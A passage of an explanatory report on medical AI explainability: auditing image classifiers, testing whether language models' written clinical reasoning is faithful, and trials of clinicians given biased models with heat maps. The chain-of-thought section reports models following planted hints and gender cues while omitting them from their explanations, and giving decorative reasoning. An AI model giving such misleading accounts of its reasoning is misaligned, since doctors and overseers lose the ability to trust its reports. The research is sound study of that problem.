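Even after correcting the label, the researchers would have to switch the feature off to test whether the network uses it. If it does, the model's statements about the heart should change while the rest of the report stays the same. They should also switch off random features that are about equally active, as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches, because almost any disturbance might change the report a little. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise argues that explanations must be understandable to people, be testable in controlled experiments and allow precise intervention.

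Another useful check would be to scramble the network's weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did to test heat maps, and train a new autoencoder on the scrambled network. If the new autoencoder's features received equally convincing names, the naming procedure would be a poor guide to what the original network had learned.

### What an audit costs

The COVID-19 audit needed fairly little computing. Each classifier took about five hours to train on one consumer graphics card, and each CycleGAN took about a week. Examining heat maps across a whole dataset is highly labour-intensive, according to the thesis, and may require medical expertise. The skin audit needed ten image generators, one for each combination of classifier and photograph type, and two dermatologists to compare the results. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, suggests that the method could also work in radiology and pathology,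 but each new audit would need its own specialists.

Testing internal features takes more computing. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues screened about 500 candidates on 100 X-rays each, which required around 50,000 reports per model before they tuned the strength of the edits. This may still take less computing than retraining. They cite about 350 hours on a high-end H200 chip for improving RadVLM through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better reports.

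A developer can run any of these tests, but outside researchers and regulators need the model's weights for most of them. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't audit several other prominent skin classifiers because the developers declined to provide the weights. A hospital without the weights can still measure accuracy on its own patients. If the software accepts edited images, the hospital can also swap the side markers on a few dozen X-rays to see whether the scores change.

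## Language models that write out their clinical reasoning

Auditing an image classifier is slow and takes specialist skill. A language model can write a page of reasoning about a patient in seconds, in language familiar to doctors.

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, calculating each from all the text so far. When it writes a chain of thought before its answer, each step becomes part of the text from which it calculates the next step and the answer. This lets the model do more computation before it answers and can make its answers more accurate. It also makes the chain look like the mechanism behind the answer, because the chain, unlike a heat map, is part of the input to that answer.

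But the original question is also part of that input, and the model can draw on it directly. Suppose an emergency note mentions chest pain, a fast heart rate, low oxygen and a recent long flight. The model might arrive at pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, from the flight alone and still write three steps about heart rate and oxygen that lead to the same diagnosis. The steps would be medically sound, but the model would have given the same answer without them. Users may not even see the full chain. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that some products hide it or show a summary by a smaller model.

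A chain of reasoning is load-bearing if changing it would change the answer, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. A load-bearing chain may be unfaithful because it leaves out a remark in the prompt that steered the reasoning from the start. A chain may also describe the decision accurately without having influenced it, like minutes written after a meeting.

### Hints that the models used and left out

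Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed early on, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. They added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning never mentioned it, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a similar example. In 100 trials, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills and age but never gender. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still didn't mention gender.

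In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited models' written reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they used Anthropic's Claude models and cut the reasoning short, added mistakes and reworded steps. If an answer stays the same after a serious mistake is added to the reasoning, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

Researchers at Anthropic then studied reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before answering. They reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that these models also used hints without mentioning them. There may have been some progress. *Lie to Me* describes another study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study tested only one kind of hint.

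Researchers disagree about what an unmentioned hint proves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the position in its title, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to look for reasons in favour of option B, and those reasons might help produce the answer. The chain would be incomplete rather than false, but a clinician would probably want to know about the hint more than anything else in the chain.

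Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied these tests to medicine. They gave three commercial models from 2025 the same 100 questions from MedQA, a question set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one test they added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B," when B was wrong.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
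| Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy lost | 65 points | 69 points | 74 points |
| Mentioned the hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

A model trained to follow instructions may reasonably treat such a blunt hint as information from the user, so following it isn't unfaithful in itself. Leaving it out of the explanation is more worrying. In a hospital, the hint might be a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter. If the model mainly copied that diagnosis but gave several medical reasons for it without mentioning the letter, a doctor could mistake the answer for an independent second opinion. Claude mentioned the hint but still followed wrong hints about as often as the others.

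The models did not show one weakness found in older models. Afolabi and colleagues showed them three worked examples in which the right answer was always B, then asked a question with a different right answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. The researchers suggest that newer models may be more robust than the ones Turpin's group tested, or that the exam questions may be too easy for the trick to work. Developers have released stronger models since, so the results for hints may also be out of date.

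### Editing the question and the chain

In another test, Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote the words in the question that supported each step of their reasoning. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again, a method adapted from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). Blacking out a quotation changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

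Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they treat as likely evidence that the models were rationalising. The comparison is misleading. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct and 92 right ones to spoil, and the deletions spoiled more of its answers than they corrected, lowering its accuracy by about two points. For the other two models, the difference between the rates could easily be due to chance. The higher correction rate mainly suggests that wrong answers are easier to change than right ones.

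In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. In some tests, they changed a clinical detail, such as the patient's age or whether a symptom was present. In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic." A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

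Across the 11 models with readable reasoning chains, 72.9% of such edits left the answer unchanged and produced no change in the reasoning that a word search could detect. The figure was 74.3% when a language model judged the chains by meaning instead. But two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. It is more telling that the edited detail appeared in only about a tenth of the chains, although a model can take a detail into account without writing it down.

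The researchers also altered the chains by deleting, replacing or reordering steps, and had the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Nine models also did about as well when they answered without any written reasoning. Accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but together these results suggest that the models' answers mostly did not depend on the chains.

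Xu and colleagues call such chains "decorative." They note that this is a weaker criticism than calling them unfaithful, because a decorative chain may still describe the model's reasons correctly. Exam questions may also need little written reasoning, especially if they were in the model's training data. Written reasoning might matter more for a long case with conflicting results.

### Removing five concepts one at a time

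Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a preprint, tested whether the concepts that a model cites are the ones that drive its answer. They gave six models 150 MedQA questions and had them name five key clinical concepts for each answer. They then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. The score for one question and one model is:

CFS = |{*c* ∈ *C* : *A*(*q* \ *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)}| / |*C*|

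Here *C* is the set of cited concepts, *A*(*q*) is the answer to the full question, and *A*(*q* \ *c*) is the answer with concept *c* removed. The Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS) is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer.

In one worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked which further finding was most likely, GPT-4o-mini chose option A, low parathyroid hormone, citing suspected DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause all of these problems.

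| Concept the model cited | Where it appears in the printed question | Answer after removal | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Small jaw, cleft palate | Unchanged | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Single large vessel | Changed to B | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Mother's history | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Nowhere | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Only as answer option A | Changed | Causal |

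Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. Two of those three are hard to interpret. The model inferred DiGeorge syndrome, which the question as printed doesn't mention. If there was nothing to remove, the answer presumably changed only because the model was run again. Hypoparathyroidism means low parathyroid hormone, which is the answer the model chose. Removing that option would force a change, and keeping it would mean the edit did nothing. For the three concepts in the case description, the score would be one in three.

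Even the change after removing the heart defect might be due to chance. In a separate test, Bolla and colleagues reworded the same question three times without changing its content, and GPT-4o-mini answered one of the three versions differently.

Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues infer that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

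### Why right answers might score lower

A model that accurately explains how it reached its diagnosis could produce the same pattern. For example, a model might add up points for each possible diagnosis and then list exactly the five findings it counted. Suppose this model receives a textbook case and a borderline one.

| | Textbook case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Points from each of the five findings | 2 | 1 |
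| Total for the chosen diagnosis | 10 | 5 |
| Total for the runner-up | 4 | 4.5 |
| Chosen diagnosis after losing any one finding | 8 | 4 |
| Does the answer change? | No | Yes |
| Score | 0 | 1 |

The explanation is perfectly faithful in both cases, but the score is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The textbook findings are redundant, like the lactate and heart rate in the sepsis example. Models are more likely to get borderline cases wrong, so wrong answers would tend to score higher even if every explanation were true.

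Other results in the paper fit this reading. Scores were higher on harder questions, with MiniMax averaging 0.035 on the easy ones and 0.382 on the hard ones. Scores were also higher when a model's answers varied more between repeated runs (the correlation between consistency and score was −0.466). Bolla and colleagues think consistent answers with low scores may come from stable shortcuts, but strong evidence would also produce them.

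Random variation probably raises the scores too. Bolla and colleagues asked each unedited question ten times, which gives a rough idea of how much.

| Model | Unedited runs that differed from the usual answer | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

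Any two unedited runs would disagree at least as often as the middle column shows. If the removal test used the same randomness setting, which the paper doesn't state, noise could account for almost all of OpenBioLLM's score but not MedGemma's, so at least some removals had a real effect.

None of this shows that the explanations were faithful. A model that had memorised the question would also keep its answer after losing one finding, and a single removal can't distinguish the two. Some inexpensive controls would help:

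- Run every unedited question again, with the same settings, and count how often the answer changes anyway.
- Remove a sentence of similar length that has no bearing on the diagnosis, which would show whether any cut unsettles the model.
- Remove the cited findings together. The honest model would give up its textbook diagnosis once enough of them had gone, but a model that hadn't used them would keep it.
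- Remove findings that the model did not cite. If these change the answer just as often, the citations say little about what mattered.

Joint removal is the most important of these controls because it deals with redundancy. It should include only concepts that are in the question. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can distort their score and recommend removing several concepts at once in future work. They also describe the score as a test of outputs that doesn't reveal the model's internal mechanism. Until someone runs these controls, 23.3% is best read as how often deleting one concept changed an exam answer, not as the share of reasons that were true.

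### Changing a finding instead of deleting it

Matton and colleagues' method deals with some of these problems. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and suggests plausible alternative values for each, such as a different age. It then rewrites the question, changing only one concept. It also writes versions that don't reveal the concept's original value. The researchers collect several answers to every version.

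They measure a concept's effect by how far the probabilities of the answers move:

effect(*C*) = average over alternatives *c*′ of Σ *p*′(*y*) log [*p*′(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, where *p*(*y*) is the probability of an answer to the original question and *p*′(*y*) is its probability after the change. If the probabilities stay the same, the effect is zero. If the probability of one of two answers falls from 99% to 90%, the effect is about 0.14. The model would usually still give the same answer, so Bolla's score would usually miss this change.

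Matton and colleagues then record how often the explanations present each concept as influential. They define faithfulness as the correlation between these rates and the measured effects across all the concepts in a question. Because the test includes concepts that the model never cited, it can find hidden influences such as gender in the nursing example. Bolla's test examines only cited concepts, so it can't detect an omission.

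Sampling many answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions. They assume that similar concepts have effects of similar size, which makes the estimates steadier but could hide an unusual case. They found that when GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered medical questions, their explanations were sometimes misleading about which evidence had influenced the answers.

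The method still changes one concept at a time, so redundancy remains a problem. It also assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others, but some single changes would create an odd patient, such as one with severe pneumonia and normal oxygen levels.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a test closer to joint removal, for software that matches patients to clinical trials. When the software rejects a patient, one language model edits the chart to resolve all the stated reasons at once. Another checks that the edits changed no other relevant facts and that the chart still makes clinical sense. Neither model is given the original verdict. If the stated reasons were the real ones and none were missing, the software should now accept the patient.

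All these tests examine the model from the outside. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and reports no clinical study that tested written reasoning by changing a model's internal activity.

### Checking a narrated explanation claim by claim

Language models also write explanations for other models, as in AICare, and researchers can check these explanations against the explained model's scores and behaviour. Kamalov checked 51,200 reports on the dementia model by splitting them into individual claims. Three small open models from the Qwen2.5 family and one recent commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote the reports.

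The software checked some claims against the Shapley scores, for example that low memory scores raised the risk. Other claims were about tests the patient hadn't had, such as "an amyloid PET scan would change this assessment." For these, Kamalov restored the hidden result, ran the dementia model again and counted the prediction as changed if it moved by at least 10 percentage points. This checks the claim against the model's behaviour, whereas comparing a claim with the Shapley scores shows only that the explanation matches them.

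Telling the open models which tests were missing raised the share they acknowledged to 88%, but did not help them judge which tests would change the assessment. They predicted a change in 71% of their claims on the subject, but one occurred in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to make the opposite mistake, dismissing tests that would have changed the prediction. Accuracy on this point reached 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Sonnet when the software returned failed claims for correction up to three times.

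The same checking did little for claims about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, because the automatic checker rarely recognised them in ordinary prose. In one sample it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction. A memory clinic physician also confirmed annotations of 50 reports from the open models. In 27 of these reports, at least one claim reversed a feature's effect or got a fact about the patient wrong, such as their sex, and the checker had flagged none of these claims.

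Sonnet reversed the direction in only two of 4,228 claims. The judges were other Claude models, calibrated on physician-confirmed reports that all came from the open models, so an independent check would be worthwhile. Even a perfectly written explanation would repeat any fault in the scores, including the credit assigned to tests that the patient never had.

### Reading the reasoning as an argument

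A doctor can also set aside where the text came from and judge it as she would an argument from a medical student, whose exact thinking she doesn't know either. For the newborn, a paediatrician can confirm the small jaw, cleft palate and heart defect, look up whether they fit DiGeorge syndrome, and order a genetic test and a hormone level. If these checks support the diagnosis, she has good reasons to accept it, even if the model only recognised an exam question. Xu and colleagues also accept that a decorative chain may help a reader check the answer.

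This is a better use of written reasoning than treating it as a report on the model. It also gives a chain of thought an advantage over a heat map, because a doctor can look up a written claim about DiGeorge syndrome. But she has to check the argument herself, since the fact that it sounds familiar shows only that it is plausible.

A doctor can also check every statement in the text and still miss an omission. Lithium in early pregnancy has been linked to a malformed tricuspid valve, and an abnormality of that valve was one of the other answer options. A convincing paragraph about DiGeorge syndrome could leave this out. The doctor would then have to think of it herself, which is hardest in the unfamiliar cases where she most needs help. Similarly, every sentence supporting the referrer's diagnosis in the misleading referral letter might be true, while the letter omits the evidence against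 it.

A sound argument for one patient is also little evidence of how well the model will reason about the next. GPT-4o-mini changed its diagnosis of the newborn when the researchers reworded the question, and it could have written a fluent case for either answer. Agreement between models doesn't help much either, because in the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited.

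Lack and colleagues would discourage showing users a model's reasons. They argue that written reasons make the software look like a thinking expert, so people defer to it instead of weighing the evidence. They also argue that even a faithful account of a wrong answer may not lead anyone to reject it. Experiments can test whether doctors check the reasoning or defer to it. In one trial, described later, radiologists read scans with a model's chain of thought.

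A hospital can test some of what a model's written reasoning doesn't show. It can give the model the same case with a wrong diagnosis in the referral letter, with the findings reworded, or with several key findings removed, and compare both the answers and the reasons.

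## Hospital clinicians given a biased model and its explanations

A developer who sees a heat map highlight an area outside the lungs can investigate and perhaps find that the model relies on a shortcut. For explanations to work as a safeguard in hospitals, busy clinicians have to notice the same thing on one patient's X-ray and disregard the prediction. In a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested whether clinicians do this. US regulatory guidance, covered later, had called for explanations as a way to limit the harm from model errors, without good evidence that they would.

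### The Michigan trial

The participants were hospitalists (doctors who care for patients admitted to hospital), nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they completed an online survey of nine vignettes (short case descriptions). Each described a patient with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs could no longer work properly, and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had each contributed to the respiratory failure. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

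According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. In three of the six, a reasonably accurate standard model made all the predictions. In the other three, a biased model made the prediction for one of the diagnoses.

The researchers randomly assigned 457 clinicians, 231 to see predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with heat maps. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572 participants, which probably includes people who started the survey but didn't complete a vignette.

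ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases. Each clinician encountered only one.

| Diagnosis | The biased model always gave a high likelihood if |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | the patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | the patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | the X-ray had a particular image filter |

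The researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heat maps, which highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

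These heat maps were implausible because the model was using something irrelevant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the problem was obvious and expected clinicians to notice it and stop relying on the predictions.

### What the heat maps changed

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
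| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Most of the loss under the biased model was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom the clinicians correctly judged not to have it. This makes sense because the biases always pushed the prediction towards disease.

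Clinicians given the biased model were 2.3 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than without them, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have helped somewhat, had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

In theory, a clinician who spotted the problem and went back to her own judgement would have regained all 11.3 points. If every clinician with a heat map either did so or was misled as badly as those without one, the trial's best estimate implies that about 20% did so (2.3 divided by 11.3). At the top of the interval, the figure would be about 64%. That would be a worthwhile benefit, but about a third of clinicians would still have been misled by a heat map that was supposed to be obviously wrong.

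Accuracy was also 1.5 points higher with heat maps under the standard model. If clinicians had been using the heat maps to distinguish good predictions from bad ones, the gain should have been much larger under the biased model, where there was far more accuracy to recover. If the heat maps had only made clinicians trust the model more, accuracy under the biased model should have fallen further. Neither pattern is clear in the results, so the trial is not evidence that heat maps increase automation bias.

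The trial doesn't show why so many clinicians missed the clue. Some may not have looked at the heat map. Others may not have known how to read it. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating." Some may have noticed the bright bones but blamed the heat map instead of the model, which would be reasonable given how unreliable heat maps can be. Others may have distrusted the model and still been influenced by its high score.

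### Objections to the trial

Clinicians on a ward, unlike those taking an online survey, can examine the patient and ask colleagues. But they are busier, and in an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Rohan Khera of Yale University and his co-authors warned that time pressure would probably compound errors from automation bias. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were clinicians who treat these patients, not radiologists, who might have made better use of the heat maps.

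A stronger objection is that the participants lacked training. Two-thirds of them didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A short lesson on what a heat map should highlight in pneumonia might have helped many of them. It could also have led them to reject good predictions that came with poor heat maps, so a trial of such training would need to measure both effects.

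A list of feature scores might have worked better, because it would have included "age 84", whereas a clinician looking at bright vertebrae has to work out that the model is responding to age. But naming age could also have made the shortcut seem more plausible, since pneumonia is common in old age. The same goes for a high body mass index and heart failure.

The trial's registration is a smaller concern. *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* (trials.co, 2023) gives the first posting date as 17 October 2023, nine months after the survey ended, so the entry can't confirm that the researchers planned their analysis in advance. But they had expected the explanations to help, and the result contradicted that expectation.

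In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tried a different safeguard, hiding wrong predictions instead of explaining them. This time they registered their plan beforehand. They tested whether 259 clinicians in nine states chose the right treatments for the same three conditions. When the model was wrong, clinicians were 62% accurate without AI and 50% accurate when they saw its predictions, a loss similar to that in the JAMA trial.

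For about half of the clinicians, the software withheld these predictions and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and no hospital product would have that information.

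Clinicians who know that a model has declined to answer evidently behave differently than they would without a model. Clinicians who see a suspicious heat map and try to ignore the prediction may do so too, so they may not return to the 73% baseline.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Researchers at Imperial College London studied how doctors respond to dangerous advice in a more realistic setting. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of 38 intensive care doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses where 19 of them looked. The eye-tracking glasses didn't work well enough for the other 19.

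Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room contained a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. For each patient:

1. The doctor assessed the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.
2. A large screen showed an AI recommendation together with four explanations.
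3. The doctor confirmed or changed the doses, and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones that called for extreme over- or underdosing. One unsafe recommendation was to increase noradrenaline sharply for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The explanations described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

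The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes those the doctors didn't stop but asked for a senior opinion on. By either measure, the doctors clearly distinguished good advice from bad, though they let about six unsafe recommendations through without asking for a senior opinion.

The doctors probably did better than the clinicians in the Michigan trial because the advice was alarming. They had already chosen their own doses and knew from their training that the recommended ones were dangerous, so they didn't need to know why the system had recommended them. A high likelihood of pneumonia in an 84-year-old with failing lungs is not as obviously wrong, so an explanation matters more in that case.

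Doctors could still be influenced by a recommendation they had stopped. On average, they shifted their noradrenaline doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe recommended doses were much further from what the doctors had chosen, and the doctors moved a similar proportion of the way towards safe and unsafe advice.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop the recommendation gave in.

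### Where the doctors looked

The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen 37% more often in unsafe scenarios than in safe ones (an average of 962 times versus 704). They didn't look significantly more at the explanations, or at the chart and monitor. Nagendran and colleagues see no sign that the explanations protected anyone from bad advice.

The gaze data are less clear than this suggests. Average fixations on explanations rose by about a quarter, from 75 to 94, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably. They attribute almost all of the extra fixations on the screen to the recommendation itself. But if 75 and 94 are averages per explanation, the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly 30%.

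A more serious limitation of the design is that each scenario had the same explanations whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so reading them carefully would have given a doctor no new evidence that the dose was dangerous. Every doctor also saw explanations every time, so the study cannot show whether they would have stopped more or fewer recommendations without them.

The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of individual explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at them. A hospital that asks its staff whether explanations are useful could therefore get enthusiastic answers and still learn little about how staff use them.

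Doctors can sometimes improve on poor advice without much explanation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care physicians made six difficult treatment decisions with the help of an imperfect AI system. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time. The physicians therefore didn't follow the system blindly, but the figures don't measure how well they would have done alone.

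### Shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

The Imperial team changed the advice and kept the explanations the same. Keeping the advice the same and changing the explanations tests whether people use an explanation's content. If clinicians make the same decisions with a scrambled explanation as with the real one, its content can't be affecting their decisions, even if they like having it there. This resembles Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test for heat maps, except that it tests the reader.

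Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind with non-clinicians. AI advice influenced the participants more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had clinicians in China try a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists its ten most important reasons. The importance scores come from a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of features.

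The researchers had adjusted these explanations to agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and the patient's blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which the experts considered wrong. After the adjustment, it counted as a reason for a higher dose. In outline, the software now chose the scores that minimised:

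mismatch with the model's outputs + Σ λₖ × (violation of medical rule *k*)

The first term keeps the explanation faithful and the second makes it plausible. A larger λₖ gives medical rule *k* more weight, even if the scores then match the model less well. The adjustment changed the explanations but not the dosing model. If the model had lowered the dose for a bad reason, the adjusted explanation could hide this. The share of reasons that experts rated fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but the experts judged the reasons against medical knowledge, not against the model's behaviour.

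Eight clinicians, four junior and four more senior, then chose doses for 40 cases in three rounds at least a week apart. They worked first unaided, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

| What the clinicians saw | Average error in units of insulin | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
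| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation to the recommended dose did not significantly reduce the error. With it, the senior clinicians became modestly more accurate but significantly more confident. Everyone saw the conditions in the same order, so some of the gains could come from practice or from seeing the same patients again.

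For 10 cases, the researchers made the explanation in the final round faulty by shuffling the scores among the features, so the score for blood sugar might appear beside body weight. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The researchers left the model's recommended dose unchanged and did not warn the clinicians.

The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that at least some of them were reading the reasons, which is useful evidence to set against the Michigan trial. But the experiment was small, with at most 80 decisions based on shuffled explanations. He and colleagues also measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. The score would fall if a clinician chose a worse dose, but it might also fall if the clinician chose the same dose with less confidence,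 which would be a sensible response to ten reasons that made no sense.

The experiment also doesn't show that clinicians can detect an unfaithful explanation. The researchers had adjusted the normal explanations to make them plausible and checked that the shuffled ones were not. The clinicians may have responded only to this difference in plausibility.

### A fuller version of the test

Nagendran and colleagues suggest an experiment with six groups, in which safe or unsafe advice comes with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Splitting the poor explanations into implausible and plausible ones would make the experiment more informative. The plausible ones could come from a language model given the patient's record and the recommendation but no other information about the system.

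| Comparison | What a difference in decisions would show |
|---|---|
| Real explanation or none, with right advice | Whether the explanation helps clinicians accept good advice |
| Real explanation or none, with wrong advice | Whether it helps them reject bad advice |
| Real or shuffled explanation | Whether they use its content |
| Real explanation or plausible invention | Whether the real one tells them something that a convincing story doesn't |

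None of the three experiments included a plausible but invented explanation. If clinicians made equally good decisions with an invented explanation as with the real one, the hospital would have no reason to think they were learning anything about the model from the real one.

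## Skin diagnosis with explanations, by doctors and by the public

In one large experiment on skin diagnosis, a language model wrote explanations much like these inventions, without knowing how another network had reached its diagnosis. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared these explanations with three other ways of presenting a prediction. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department.

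The 623 members of the public took a short lesson on the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border. Each then looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the lesion was a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The 153 primary care physicians typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. A group of 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians.

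The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four forms of advice:

- the network's bare prediction, with its confidence level
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the prediction with three similar photographs from the training data that had the same diagnosis
- the prediction with short written reasons from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images

They also randomly varied whether participants saw the advice before or after making their first judgement.

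The researchers chose the photographs so that the advice was right in 10 of 12 cases for the public and about 9.5 of 12 for the physicians. The public's figure is realistic, because the melanoma network had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) of 85%. The physicians' network scored only 48% on the four main conditions, so the physicians received much more accurate advice than the network would give in a clinic.

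### Reasons written for another network's diagnosis

The network made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V explained it. GPT-4V's prompt contained the photograph, the network's diagnosis, and an instruction to explain the reason for that diagnosis using only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V received no other information from the network, so its explanation could be plausible but couldn't report the mechanism behind the diagnosis. The same was true of the reasons GPT-4 wrote for the intensive care predictions in Hou and Wang's study.

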